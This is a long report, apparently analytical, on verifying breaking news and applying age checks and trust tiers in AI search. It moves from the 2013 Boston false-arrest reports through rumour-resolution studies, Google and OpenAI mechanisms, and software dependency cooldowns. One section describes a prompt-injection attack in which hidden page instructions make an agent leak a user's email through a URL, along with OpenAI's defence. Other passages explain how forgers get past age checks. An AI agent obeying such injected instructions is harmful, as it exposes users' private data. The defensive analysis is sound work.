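AP's staff must be certain that a picture from the internet is unmanipulated and shows what people say it shows. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, a bystander's photograph appeared to show one of the suspects leaving the scene. AP's director of photography told the journalism institute Poynter (2013) that the photograph looked like a composite on close inspection, but that compression in a low-resolution file can create the same impression. So AP went to David Green, the Florida businessman who had taken it.

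When reporters can't confirm something important, they can publish it with attribution. In May 2013 The New York Times reported that the Boston bombing suspects had first planned to attack on the Fourth of July. WAMC's *Reports Boston Bombing Suspects Had Planned July 4 Attack* (2013) attributes the claim to unnamed officials and says that NPR, the American public radio network, had not independently confirmed it. It also says that the Times first cited one official and later two. AP's current rules are stricter about borrowed stories. Staff must get another outlet's anonymous material on the record or at least confirm it themselves, and hold the story if they have doubts.

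Both agencies promise to correct errors promptly. AP requires the word "correction" and forbids softer terms such as "clarifies". It also asks subscribers who used the wrong information to publish the correction.

### The arrest that never happened

On 17 April 2013, two days after the Boston bombing, several of the best-known US news organisations wrongly reported that the police had a suspect. The times below are Eastern, and most come from an account in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper.

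| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:41pm | AP reports that an arrest is imminent |
| 1:45pm | CNN reports an arrest |
| 1:53pm | The Boston Globe tweets the same, without giving a source |
| 1:55pm | Fox News reports an arrest |
| 1:59pm | The Globe tweets that its source is CNN |
| 2:02pm | AP reports that a suspect is in custody |
| 2:33pm | Boston police say there has been no arrest |
| 2:50pm | The FBI issues a denial |

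*Conflicting Reports on Alleged Boston Suspect Flood Social Media* (Shalby, 2013) gives the time of the police denial, and Scoop's *No Arrest Made in Bombing Investigation* (2013) gives the time of the FBI's denial. Shalby puts the Globe's report before CNN's, but the Globe's second tweet makes the order in the table more likely.

#### Which check failed?

The Associated Press (AP) is supposed to look for a second source before it publishes a claim. Its *Correction, issued April 18, 2013* says that a report rested on one law enforcement official, who insisted on anonymity and stood by the claim even after it was denied. In HuffPost's *AP Executive Editor*, top editor Kathleen Carroll calls the agency's one-source rule "very firm", and its standards editor admits that AP broke its own principles for one-source stories.

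The official had supplied details, including that federal marshals would take the suspect to a Boston courthouse. AP's exception for single sources favours this kind of detail, which may be why the claim seemed safe, though neither editor says so.

CNN's error is harder to explain, because a spokeswoman said the network had three credible local and federal sources, which would have met the usual standard. Perhaps none of the three had direct knowledge, or all had heard the same rumour. Shalby mentions another theory, that somebody confused "custody" with "arrest".

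The Globe's first tweet repeated CNN's claim as if it were the paper's own. The paper later published its own report that a suspect was in custody, but its source, who had a strong record, was wrong. The editor told Nieman Reports' *The Signal and the Noise* that the report came from a "gold standard" law enforcement source and stayed online for about an hour.

#### How the error spread

Other outlets copied the reports within minutes. WGNA's *CNN FBI Has Video of Bombing Suspect*, a running update by a local radio station, carried CNN's claim at 1:49 and AP's at 2:06. The station honestly told its readers that no official had made a statement and that it was relying on CNN and AP. But it also wrote that AP was reporting an arrest, when AP had said only that an arrest was imminent and then that a suspect was in custody. This error made AP appear to confirm CNN's claim, although the two had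 reported different things.

The false report also produced what looked like evidence. Reporters and police went to the courthouse, and WGNA posted helicopter footage of the building. Viewers could reasonably take the footage as a sign that the suspect was inside.

One newspaper had been printing AP's story for almost half an hour when the correction arrived, according to Poynter (2013), and some copies couldn't be taken back. AP reported the FBI's denial that afternoon but didn't issue a formal correction until the next day. Carroll said AP should have moved faster.

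### How did the cautious outlets do?

ABC, CBS and NBC all interrupted their normal programmes to cover the investigation, but they didn't report the false claim that someone had been arrested. NBC's Pete Williams pointed out on air that usually reliable sources were contradicting each other, and added, "We can't just flip a coin on this."

The PBS programme NewsHour relayed AP's first alert that an arrest was imminent, then stopped tweeting about it when reports began to conflict.

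The cautious outlets did well in reputation. Nieman Lab's *This Week in Review* (2013) describes praise for Williams and for The New York Times' restraint, and ridicule for CNN. CNN still got high ratings for its coverage, so the audience didn't obviously punish it. Carroll complained that people rarely remember when AP held back a story that turned out to be wrong, while its mistakes "live on and on and on".

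Williams, who had shown good judgment in Boston, later discussed a false report on air. In January 2015, after the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, NBC reported that one suspect was dead and two were in custody. Williams withdrew the report later that evening, explaining that it came from two American counterterrorism officials (Poynter, 2015). Two sources and a reporter with a recent reputation for caution had not been enough to prevent the error.

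Commentators disagreed about what reporters should do with rumours that the public has already heard. John Herrman and Ben Smith of BuzzFeed, both included in Nieman Lab's round-up, argued that readers will see rumours anyway and that journalists should put them in context. Felix Salmon of Reuters replied that misinformation shouldn't set the news agenda. For AI search, Herrman and Smith have the better case. A newspaper can ignore a rumour, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rumoured arrest has usually heard the rumour already, so an answer that leaves it out won't help them much.

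### How long do rumours take to resolve?

The best-known measurement comes from *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015), which collected tweets about nine events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack, a siege in a Sydney café and a rumour that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto. Journalists followed the events as they happened, then picked out the rumours, decided which were true and, where they could, marked the tweet that settled each one.

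The researchers analysed a random sample of 330 conversations that started with a rumour. The rumour proved true in 159 of them and false in 68. In the other 103, almost a third of the sample, nobody ever resolved it.

True rumours took a median of about 2 hours to resolve, and false ones more than 14. Most true rumours were settled within 5 hours, while many false ones were still open after 10. Zubiaga and colleagues think this is because disproving something is harder than confirming it. A hospital can confirm in one sentence that it has admitted a patient, but establishing that no hospital has takes many phone calls.

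These medians are rough estimates. The journalists found a deciding tweet for only 129 of the 227 conversations about true or false rumours, and those came from about 41 separate stories. For the largest events, the sample included only rumours that people had retweeted many times, so it is weak evidence about claims that few people see. The journalists also chose the deciding tweets with hindsight, and someone reading at the time might have needed longer to know which tweet to believe.

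#### Could readers tell which rumours were true?

Not very well. While a rumour was unresolved, people who replied tended to support it whether it was true or false. Denials outnumbered support only for false rumours that somebody had already debunked. (The researchers also calculate a support ratio for each rumour, but their printed formula can't produce the negative values they report, so only the general direction is safe to use.)

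An account's popularity and the evidence in its posts were also poor guides to whether a rumour was true. Users who supported rumours had more followers, relative to the number of accounts they followed, than users who denied them, and most of the accounts with the highest ratios belonged to news organisations. In the median false rumour, 89% of the tweets assessed offered some kind of evidence, such as a link or a picture, before the rumour was resolved, compared with 85% in the median true one. An AI system that favoured popular accounts and posts with links would have had little protection against false rumours.

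Retweets of an unresolved rumour peaked in the first few minutes and fell off within about 20 minutes. If questions to chatbots follow the same pattern, people ask about a rumour most when least is known about it.

#### How far behind are the fact-checks?

A different kind of study found a similar number. *Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016) collected tweets between October 2015 and January 2016 that linked to any of 71 fake news sites or six fact-checking sites. About 1.29 million tweets linked to the fake news sites and 155,000 to the fact-checking sites, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

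The researchers then compared how the two kinds of tweet rose and fell over time, shifting one series against the other hour by hour. The two matched best when fact-checks trailed fake news by about 13 hours, and the paper summarises the typical lag as 10 to 20 hours.

This result is much rougher than it sounds. It compares total traffic rather than matching each false story with the article that debunked it. The data were also smoothed over 24 hours to remove the daily cycle, and the collection script crashed twice. Most importantly, the lag measures when people shared fact-checks, which can be long after publication.

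The 13 hours here and the 14 hours in the rumour study therefore do not confirm each other, because the first is how far one stream of links trailed another and the second is how long it took to settle individual rumours. Both figures are about a decade old, and detection can be much faster. Shao and colleagues mention that during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, journalists took less than an hour to correct a false report that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded.

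### Waiting for an hour or waiting for an answer

A fixed delay would have worked in Boston. The police denied CNN's report 48 minutes after the network aired it, so an AI search service that held every new claim for an hour would have received the denial before releasing the report, as long as it didn't also hold the denial. But this case was unusually easy because the police and the FBI knew the truth and were willing to announce it.

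Zubiaga and colleagues' figures suggest how well a fixed delay would work. Suppose a system holds each rumour for two hours, then releases it unless someone has debunked it. By then reporters have confirmed about half of the true rumours, but few of the false ones have been debunked, so most of them are released. Extending the wait to five hours delays the true rumours further and still lets many false ones through.

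Now suppose the system releases a rumour only when someone confirms it. It releases half of the true rumours within about two hours and most of the rest within five. It holds back false ones unless someone confirms them by mistake, as happened in Boston. Compared with a five-hour delay, this rule is faster for most true rumours and safer against false ones.

The study included 159 true rumour conversations and 68 false ones, so 30% were false. If half of the true ones have been confirmed after two hours and none of the false ones have been debunked, about 80 true and 68 false remain, and the false share rises to 46%. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that the conversations without a deciding tweet followed the same timing. Still, it shows that a popular claim about a big event becomes more doubtful the longer it goes without confirmation, whereas under a fixed delay the passing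 of time counts in the claim's favour.

Some claims are never confirmed, so a newsroom that waits for confirmation will never publish them. Almost a third of the conversations in the study would have stayed on hold permanently, and some of those rumours may have been true. Newsrooms handle such claims by attributing them to whoever made them, as NPR did with the report about the Fourth of July. An AI search service could do the same and keep the warning in its answer.

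#### Higher stakes, different rules

Newsrooms also apply different standards to different claims. AP requires a senior manager to vet any material that conveys a kidnapper's demands. If a story portrays someone negatively, AP's reporters must try to reach that person and allow a reasonable time for a reply, but how long is reasonable can depend on the story's urgency.

In coverage of the Boston bombing, the description of a suspect deserved a higher standard than the time of a press conference, because a mistake could put innocent people in danger rather than inconvenience a few reporters. CNN's John King told viewers he was reluctant to repeat the description, then said that officials had described a "dark-skinned male" leaving a package. An hour later, CBS News tweeted that the authorities were looking for a white male.

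Even trusted sources may sometimes have to meet a higher standard. In the week after the false arrest reports, hackers took over AP's Twitter account and posted that there had been explosions at the White House. Share prices briefly plunged. A trust tier that let AP's posts through at once would have let this one through, but requiring a second news organisation to confirm an attack on the White House would have stopped it. So many reporters work there that a second organisation would probably have confirmed a real attack quickly.

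### When copies look like confirmation

The newsroom method relies on independent confirmation, which is a weakness if software is to use it. Suppose each report has a 10% chance of being wrong. If three reporters make their errors independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still one in ten. The published reports may look the same in both cases.

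At 2:10pm on the day of the false arrest reports, a program that counted sources would have found CNN, Fox, AP and the Globe roughly in agreement, along with local outlets. Some of the copying between outlets was easy to detect, because WGNA named its sources and a program can search for phrases such as "according to CNN". But the Globe's first tweet gave no source, and for six minutes it looked like independent confirmation.

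The anonymous officials were harder to check. CNN cited three, Fox two and AP one. None of the organisations named them, so an outsider couldn't tell whether there were six officials or three, or whether they had all got the information from the same place. An AP manager is supposed to know who the source is and can ask how the source knows, but a program that reads the finished article can't do either.

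An AI search service could also check whether reliable outlets covering an event omit or deny its most dramatic claim. In the Boston case, such disagreement was probably the most useful clue. Three broadcast networks were covering the story at the time without mentioning an arrest, and Shalby lists NBC, CBS, NPR and Reuters as reporting that there had been none. The service could have told users that CNN was reporting an arrest from unnamed sources and that NBC was not. Fox's Megyn Kelly did roughly this at 2:15, when the network was backing away from its own report, and told viewers that "we don't know".

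An outlet's silence about a claim is less reliable evidence against it than a denial, because the outlet may not have had a reporter in the right place. If NBC didn't mention a reported arrest in Boston, that would be a reason to doubt the report, but its silence about a burst pipe in a small town would not.

Unlike a program, a journalist can also lose a job over an error. AP warns that breaches of its policies can lead to dismissal, and Nieman Lab reports that Reuters fired its deputy social media editor, apparently over tweets about the Boston news. AP also knows which subscribers receive its stories and can ask them to print a correction. Someone who got a false answer from a chatbot and closed the window would normally never learn that it was wrong. To send corrections as AP does, the chatbot's operator would have to record which answers relied on which report and contact the people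 who had read them.

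## Which age checks and trust tiers do search engines and AI companies already use?

Google favours new pages for some searches and generally starts a new page with the standing of its site. Leaked documentation suggests that Google has also used a site's age to hold back spam, which would be a kind of probation period. OpenAI checks whether a crawler has already seen a web address before an agent opens it, but does this to protect users' private data, not to screen out falsehoods. Experiments suggest that many language models prefer text with a recent date, so an age check may have to counteract that preference.

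### Google's published rules

Google's guide to ranking systems describes "query deserves freshness" systems, which show newer pages when people are likely to want them. Someone searching for a newly released film probably wants reviews, not articles from the start of production. A search for "earthquake" normally returns advice on preparing for one, but may return news soon after an earthquake. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* likewise describes giving freshness more weight for current news than for dictionary definitions.

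Raising new pages in the first hours of an event is roughly the reverse of a probation period, because few people have checked those pages yet. It's still a reasonable choice for a search engine, since someone searching for today's earthquake needs pages written today. But it can also raise newly forged pages about the event along with reporters' pages.

Google tries to limit the damage with systems that favour authoritative pages and original reporting. It also shows an advisory with search tips when a topic is changing quickly or when its systems have little confidence in the results. The advisory suits data voids because it applies to the whole search, so Google doesn't need to identify which result is false.

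Google's spam policies also include something close to a trust tier, because Google generally assumes that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. A new report on a broadcaster's site therefore benefits from the broadcaster's standing, an advantage that the first page on a new domain lacks.

The presumption gives people a reason to get their pages onto somebody else's site. Google's site reputation policy covers third-party content published on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking, such as a low-quality advertising page about casinos on a medical site. Human reviewers examine any such section that Google detects. Outside the European Economic Area (EEA), reviewers may penalise the pages. Inside the EEA, Google may instead separate the section from the main site and rank it on its own, although the section doesn't lose the main site's ranking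 signals immediately.

Forums and comment sections can carry strangers' posts without breaching this policy. A separate rule covers spam from users, but one well-written false post may not look like spam, and most of the platforms that Liu and colleagues tested published posts from new accounts within minutes.

#### Buying an old domain

A site's age is a useful sign of trust only if nobody can buy it. Google's policies therefore also cover expired domain abuse, in which somebody buys a lapsed domain and fills it with low-value content, mainly to manipulate search rankings. Google's examples include casino content on a former elementary school's site and commercial medical products on the former site of a medical charity.

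The rule depends on the buyer's purpose, so an honest business can still reuse an expired domain. It also covers only search, and someone who buys an expired domain to poison an image dataset doesn't need the site to rank. Carlini and colleagues showed that this kind of poisoning was possible.

#### The 2026 change for AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the update extended existing rules without adding new ones. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses, while the old wording didn't mention AI.

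A site that breaks Google's rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The rules also forbid impersonating a business, which would cover the fake Daily Aus page. But Google's software or staff must first recognise the violation. The change gives Google clearer grounds to act once they do, and it doesn't make any page wait.

### What the 2024 leak adds

In 2024, internal documentation for Google's search software appeared for several days on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before Google removed it. The documentation lists more than 14,000 attributes, pieces of information the software can store about things like pages and sites.

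One of these is called *hostAge*. *Secrets from the Algorithm*, an analysis by the search marketing agency iPullRank, quotes the documentation as giving its purpose as "to sandbox fresh spam in serving time". Search marketers use "sandbox" for a period in which new sites supposedly can't rank well. Google's John Mueller replied "There is no sandbox" in 2019 when someone asked how long a new website takes to get out of it.

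iPullRank concludes that there was a sandbox after all. That goes a little too far. The documentation mentions fresh *spam*, and Mueller was answering a question about new websites in general. Both statements could be true if Google used age only against sites that its spam filters already suspected. A rule like that would do little against a forgery that doesn't look like spam.

There is some reason to think the hostAge attribute was in use. HexDocs' *GoogleApi.ContentWarehouse.V1.Model.PerDocData*, a copy of the documentation for the record containing hostAge, includes an engineers' note that the record should only hold data used during search. But engineers don't always remove old fields, and the documentation doesn't give the weight of each attribute.

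According to heise online's *Accidental look behind the scenes*, Google confirmed that the leak was authentic, but a spokesperson warned against drawing false conclusions from outdated and incomplete information. MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context* reports that the company also declined to discuss how particular ranking systems work. That is reasonable, because a spammer who knew the length of a sandbox could wait it out. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the leak whether Google still uses hostAge, how long any sandbox lasts or whether it affects AI answers.

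iPullRank also thinks Google probably judges a new page by the strength of its site's homepage until the page has earned links of its own. This is an inference from one attribute, but it fits the presumption that Google has made public.

A 2016 Google slide, which iPullRank reproduces, suggests how fast the freshness systems could be. It shows searches for "Dilma", the first name of Brazil's president at the time, spiking five minutes after the announcement of impeachment proceedings. A search engine that can detect breaking news this quickly could use the same signal to apply stricter rules to new sites during the event, as well as to look for newer pages.

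### OpenAI's check on links

OpenAI has published a detailed account of a check that looks like an age check but is meant to stop AI agents from leaking user data. Agents often open web pages without asking the user. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a page, a technique called prompt injection. For example, the attacker might instruct the agent to open a URL on the attacker's site with the user's email address added to the end. The attacker can then read the email address in the site's logs, even if the agent never mentions it in the chat.

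OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the defence:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts builds a list of public web addresses.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address on the list.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks for permission.

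An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research tool use the same mechanism, according to the company's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*.

The check can delay new pages by accident, because a page published ten minutes ago may not be on the list yet. But the delay ends as soon as the crawler records the address, and OpenAI doesn't mention a minimum age. Once the crawler had found the Crabtree article, an agent could have opened it without a warning. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

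OpenAI also explains why it didn't just make a list of trusted sites, and its reasons apply to trust tiers too. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can use a link on a trusted domain to send visitors to a malicious one. An AI search service would therefore have to assign the tier based on the final page it reaches. OpenAI also worries that a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would click through the warnings without reading them.

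### Preferences that look like trust tiers

Tests of AI search show that some services favour certain kinds of source, but the tests can't show whether a company set a rule. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources of Google's search results with those of four AI systems on 300 questions about consumer electronics, sorting them into independent media, company websites and social platforms.

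| System | Independent media | Social platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 41% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | about 8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 50% | about 11% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 1% |

A strict tier against user posts might produce Claude's 1%, but so might a search tool that happens to return more reviews, or a model that can use reviews more easily. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. In Chen and Koudas's later study of home internet questions, Reddit alone supplied 13% of Gemini's citations. The models in the table are also more than a year old.

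Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT favours websites its model learned about in training, and adds the names of brands it learned about to its own search queries. This could put new sites at a disadvantage, because a site that didn't exist when the model was trained can't benefit. The effect resembles an unintended trust tier based on familiarity rather than reliability.

An AI service also can't assume that Google's age checks will protect it. In 1,000 requests for product and service rankings, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the domains each AI system cited with the domains in Google's top ten results. The average overlap ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity. Even for Gemini, which uses Google Search, it was 11%. A doubtful page that Google demotes in its own results may still be near the top of the list that an AI model reads.

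### Blocks on newly registered domains

Some network-security filters use a blunter age check and block every domain registered in the past few days or weeks. Criminals often register a domain for one fraud and abandon it once it appears on blocklists, so these filters treat a new domain's lack of a record as a warning.

Skyhigh Security, which sells web filters, argues that domain age alone isn't enough for a useful decision. People often register legitimate sites and start using them within days or even hours, so blocking new domains for longer catches more malicious sites but also more harmless ones. Domain age also misses new sites on old domains, since the owner of an established domain can create almost unlimited subdomains, each with its own content. For example, a blog started today on a ten-year-old hosting service can appear to be ten years old.

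These blocks are weak evidence for a probation period in AI search, even where they work well. A network filter screens for threats such as malware and password theft, and a site can be free of both and still publish a story about an invented hero. The consequences of wrongly excluding a site also differ. An office worker who can't open a new shop's website for a week is mildly annoyed, but an AI search service that ignores every new domain may miss the official site a town sets up after a flood.

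### Do AI systems prefer newer text?

Several studies suggest that they do, though the size of the preference is less certain than the headline figures imply.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared the age of the pages AI systems cited with the age of Google's results, using 100 requests for rankings in each of two subjects.

| System | Median age, electronics | Median age, cars |
|---|---|---|
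| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 148 days |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 162 days |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 217 days |
| Google Search | 130 days | 493 days |

The AI systems clearly cited newer pages, but the comparison relies on dates found on the pages, and the researchers could find a date for only 44% of Google's results about cars, compared with 73% of GPT-4o's. The undated pages may be older or newer than the rest. We also can't infer from a median age of two months how the systems treat a page in its first day. Chen and Koudas found only a slight, inconsistent advantage for newer pages within individual websites.

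#### Changing only the date

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models as rerankers to isolate the effect of a date. A reranker puts the most relevant search results first, so it helps decide what a model reads before answering.

The researchers asked each model to rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then added an invented publication date to every passage and asked again. The last-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, the one above it got 1 January 2024, and so on up to the first-ranked passage, which got 1 January 1926. They changed nothing else in the text.

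All seven models moved newer-looking passages up. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and query set, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models were generally less affected.

If a model had ranked purely by date, the top ten would have become 90 years newer, so a shift of 4.8 years is small. The design also exaggerates the effect. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered it had to be newer than the one it replaced. The order would probably have changed somewhat even if the researchers had added a meaningless label or just asked the model to rank the list twice, and any resulting change in the top ten would have counted as a preference for newer text.

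A second test used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Each of four models chose one passage from each pair, and the researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025. The models switched to the newer-looking passage in 9% to 25% of pairs. This result is easier to interpret but has the same weakness, because a model that was almost indifferent might have switched even without the dates.

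A recent date probably helps a passage, at least with the 2023 and 2024 models that Fang and colleagues tested, but it rarely outweighs relevance. It should matter most when the candidates are about equally relevant, as an original article and a copy with a newer date would be.

### How a false date beats an age check

The publisher chooses the date on a page, so an age check that relies on it is easy to defeat. Suppose an AI search service holds new pages for seven days and calculates their age from the stated publication date. A forger could backdate a new page by more than a year, and the service would use it immediately.

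A forger can also make an old page look new to a system that rewards recency. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most page updates are minor, such as a corrected typo, yet they can still reset the "last updated" date. If a service uses stated dates both to check a page's age and to reward recency, a forger can pick whichever date helps more.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested a related problem, documents that were once true but had become outdated. Each set contained one current document and two outdated ones, and the software ranked them by both relevance and recency. The recency score helped when the dates were reliable but helped little when they were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

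A *first-seen record* avoids most of this because the search company logs when its own crawler first found a page, and the publisher can't backdate that entry. In the example above, the crawler can't have found the forged page before Monday, so the page waits until at least the following Monday, whatever date it displays.

A first-seen record can also be wrong, but usually in the safer direction. A crawler may find a page years after its publication, and this late discovery can delay the page unnecessarily by making it look too new, but it can't normally make a new page look old. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Experimental New Domain / Domain Age API*, a public service that looks up the age of domains, comes with a warning that a domain may be older than its first-seen date. The service combines its own network logs with information from domain registrars and public logs of website security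 certificates. When Johannes Ullrich, who built it, imported a list of old and popular domains, they all got the artificial date of 31 January 2011. This doesn't matter for a probation period, because every domain on the list was old enough to pass.

#### First seen where?

A first-seen record helps only if it applies to the right thing, which may be a site, a page or a passage of text.

| Date that starts the clock | How a forger could get around it |
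|---|---|
| Publication date on the page | Write an earlier date |
| Registration of the domain | Buy an old domain or post on an established site |
| Crawler first saw the site | Buy an old domain or post on an established site |
| Crawler first saw the address | Publish something harmless and replace it later |
| Crawler first saw the text | Wait until the hold ends |

The last option is the safest, but applying it to whole pages would be a nuisance because fixing a typo would restart the waiting period. It makes more sense to compare passages and hold only the new ones.

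The leaked documentation suggests that Google already had much of the necessary information. According to iPullRank, Google stored when a domain was last created and last expired, which would help it notice when an old domain had changed hands. It also stored a history of each address, with the last 20 changes available for comparison. It recorded the date shown on the page, any date in the address or title, and a date estimated from the page's content and links. A difference of several years between these dates is a reason to look more closely.

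Google did use stated dates for some things, though. *GoogleApi.ContentWarehouse.V1.Model.QualityNavboostCrapsAgingData*, HexDocs' documentation for part of a system that tracks clicks, describes sorting pages into those less than a week, a month or a year old according to the date on the page. The spam sandbox may have used a different date, so a false date on a page would not necessarily have bypassed it.

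Common Crawl publishes an index with one row for every web host in each crawl, so developers of training data can look up the first indexed crawl that includes a particular site. This would identify new sites before training, but not new comments on old sites.

#### Keep the date away from the model

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that, with some models, it is risky to provide the first-seen date along with the text and leave the level of caution to the model.

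Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. For example, one ice hockey player's page listed the Columbus Blue Jackets in the older version and the Boston Bruins in the newer one. Each version came with its edit time and a collection date, the day somebody supposedly fetched the copy. The question concerned a date after both edits, so the newer version had the right answer.

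They then swapped only the two collection dates, which were a day apart. The answers should have stayed the same, because fetching an old copy today doesn't make its contents newer. But when the older version had the collection date that matched the day in the question, the accuracy of five open-weight models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest, fell from 77% to 28%. In a smaller test, telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped.

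The strongest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost 0.4 to 2.3 points on Wikipedia pages, which could be due to chance. The other models had large losses only when the collection dates were close to the day in the question. Dates months later had much less effect. But people who ask about breaking news are asking about today, which is also a new page's first-seen date, so a probation period would often produce the difficult case, in which the two dates are close.

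It is safer for ordinary software to apply the age rule and pass on only the text that the model may use. When Oh and colleagues had software pick the right version in advance, accuracy on questions about the earlier of two dates was 15 to 31 points higher than when the model saw both versions without collection dates. The researchers warn that a rule like this can also discard later corrections. A probation period would likewise hold back a publisher's correction of an earlier mistake whenever that correction is the newest text on the page.

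## Does anyone find the problem while content waits?

A waiting period only helps if somebody examines the content in the meantime. The best measurements of whether anyone does come from software, where many developers now wait a few days before installing new releases. Waiting seems to work fairly well there, largely because security companies scan releases as soon as they appear, but hardly anyone does the same for claims on the web.

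### Readers and scanners

Some ordinary readers have to see a false page before any of them can discover that it's false. Scanners (programs that inspect new content automatically) and paid reviewers can find the problem before the public sees the page. This difference between readers and inspectors matters most when many AI systems wait to use new content at the same time.

Suppose readers would discover a false page at an average rate of *r* times a day if nobody waited. If a share *f* of those readers use systems that hold the page back, and scanners discover it at a rate of *s*, the combined rate is

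λ = *s* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

and the chance that nobody has discovered the problem after *W* days is e^(−λ*W*).

With *r* = 1, a seven-day wait and no scanners, the page has about a 0.1% chance of going undiscovered all week if almost nobody else waits. That chance rises to 50% if 90% of readers wait, and to 100% if everyone does. Adding scanners with *s* = 1 brings it back to 0.1%, even when everyone waits. These rates are invented, and the formula assumes that discovery is as likely on day 30 as on day one, which Wikipedia's long-lived hoaxes contradict. But the formula shows why a wait that works for a few cautious people can stop working once everyone adopts it.

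In AI search, *f* rarely reaches 1, because a held page is still on the open web. People found the Crabtree forgery while it was spreading on X, and they would have found it just as quickly if every chatbot had been holding it back. Problems are more likely to go unnoticed during the hold on pages that few people visit directly.

### How a package manager waits

Programmers build much of their software from packages, pieces of code that other people publish on registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A program called a package manager downloads and updates them. In a supply chain attack, someone takes over a package, often with stolen credentials, and publishes a malicious version. Automated tools may install that version in thousands of projects before a human has looked at it.

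A *cooldown* is a minimum age for new versions. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, describes how the main package managers apply one. In outline, it works like this:

1. The user sets a minimum age, such as seven days.
2. The package manager gets a list of versions from the registry, with the time when each was uploaded.
3. It ignores every version younger than the minimum.
4. It installs the newest version that remains.

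If a package has versions that are 30, 10 and 2 days old, the user gets the 10-day-old one. Users lose less by waiting for a package update than by waiting for news, because there is usually an older version that works.

In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff published *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, the analysis that made cooldowns popular. Woodruff looked at ten past attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A seven-day cooldown would have protected its users from those eight, and a 14-day cooldown would have protected them from all but one of the ten. The exception, an attack on the widely used compression tool xz, took five weeks to discover.

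Woodruff calls the sample of ten attacks very small. Even if it were random, a 95% confidence interval for the share that lasted less than a week would run from about 44% to 97%. The sample isn't random, because undiscovered attacks can't be on the list.

The blogger insanitybit (2025) makes a more basic objection in a reply titled *on dependency cooldowns*. The attacks happened when most people updated quickly, so we don't know how long they would have lasted if most people had waited. Somebody discovered the xz attack because a system running the bad version was slower than it should have been. With fewer early users, the discovery might have come later.

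### Free-riding on the first victims

Woodruff's critics also object on moral grounds. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait rely on others to install the bad release, get hacked and raise the alarm. Paterson writes, "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first." Those who get hacked first are mostly people who don't know that cooldowns exist.

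If only victims discover attacks, the objection is right. Suppose one user in 10,000 notices that something is wrong. On average, about 10,000 people will use the bad release before anyone notices, whether that takes a day or a year. Cooldowns then change who those people are but don't reduce their number.

In a thread that carlana posted on the forum Lobsters, Woodruff agrees that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says that the free-riding is on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware as fast as possible. People did fall victim to the recent attacks, but Woodruff doesn't think that was necessary for the attacks to be discovered promptly.

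The record from 2026 mostly supports this. The table draws on Woodruff's reply, insanitybit's notes, a list of attacks in Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* (2026), and Heffner's *patch fast let it bake*.

| Package | Who noticed | How long the attack lasted |
|---|---|---|
| axios (March 2026) | Socket, a security company, within about six minutes | about three hours |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | security scanners | hours |
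| xinference (April 2026) | a user, who reported it | until some hours after the report |
| xz | someone with a slow system | five weeks |

If Heffner's times are right, detection (*D*) in the axios case took six minutes and removal (*A*) took nearly three hours. Even a near-perfect scanner would therefore not have protected people who installed the package straight away, but waiting a few hours would have. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* recommends waiting a week, or at least a day. Datadog sells security products, as do most of the companies that publish such figures.

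Paterson replied to Woodruff that if scanners find the malware anyway, there is no reason to let anyone install it first. The registry could put each new release in an upload queue, where scanners and volunteer testers could examine it before the public got it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds most new packages in its "unstable" branch for two to ten days before moving them to "testing". Woodruff agreed that a queue would be the better design but thought it politically harder, because someone at the registry would have to decide which urgent releases could skip it, and registry operators are reluctant to take on that work.

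An AI company could build a queue for its own service without anyone's permission. This queue is a quarantine if the company sends the stored pages to scanners or reviewers. If the company only stores them, the queue is a cooldown, and the company depends on outsiders to find the problem and on someone to tell it.

### When waiting becomes the default

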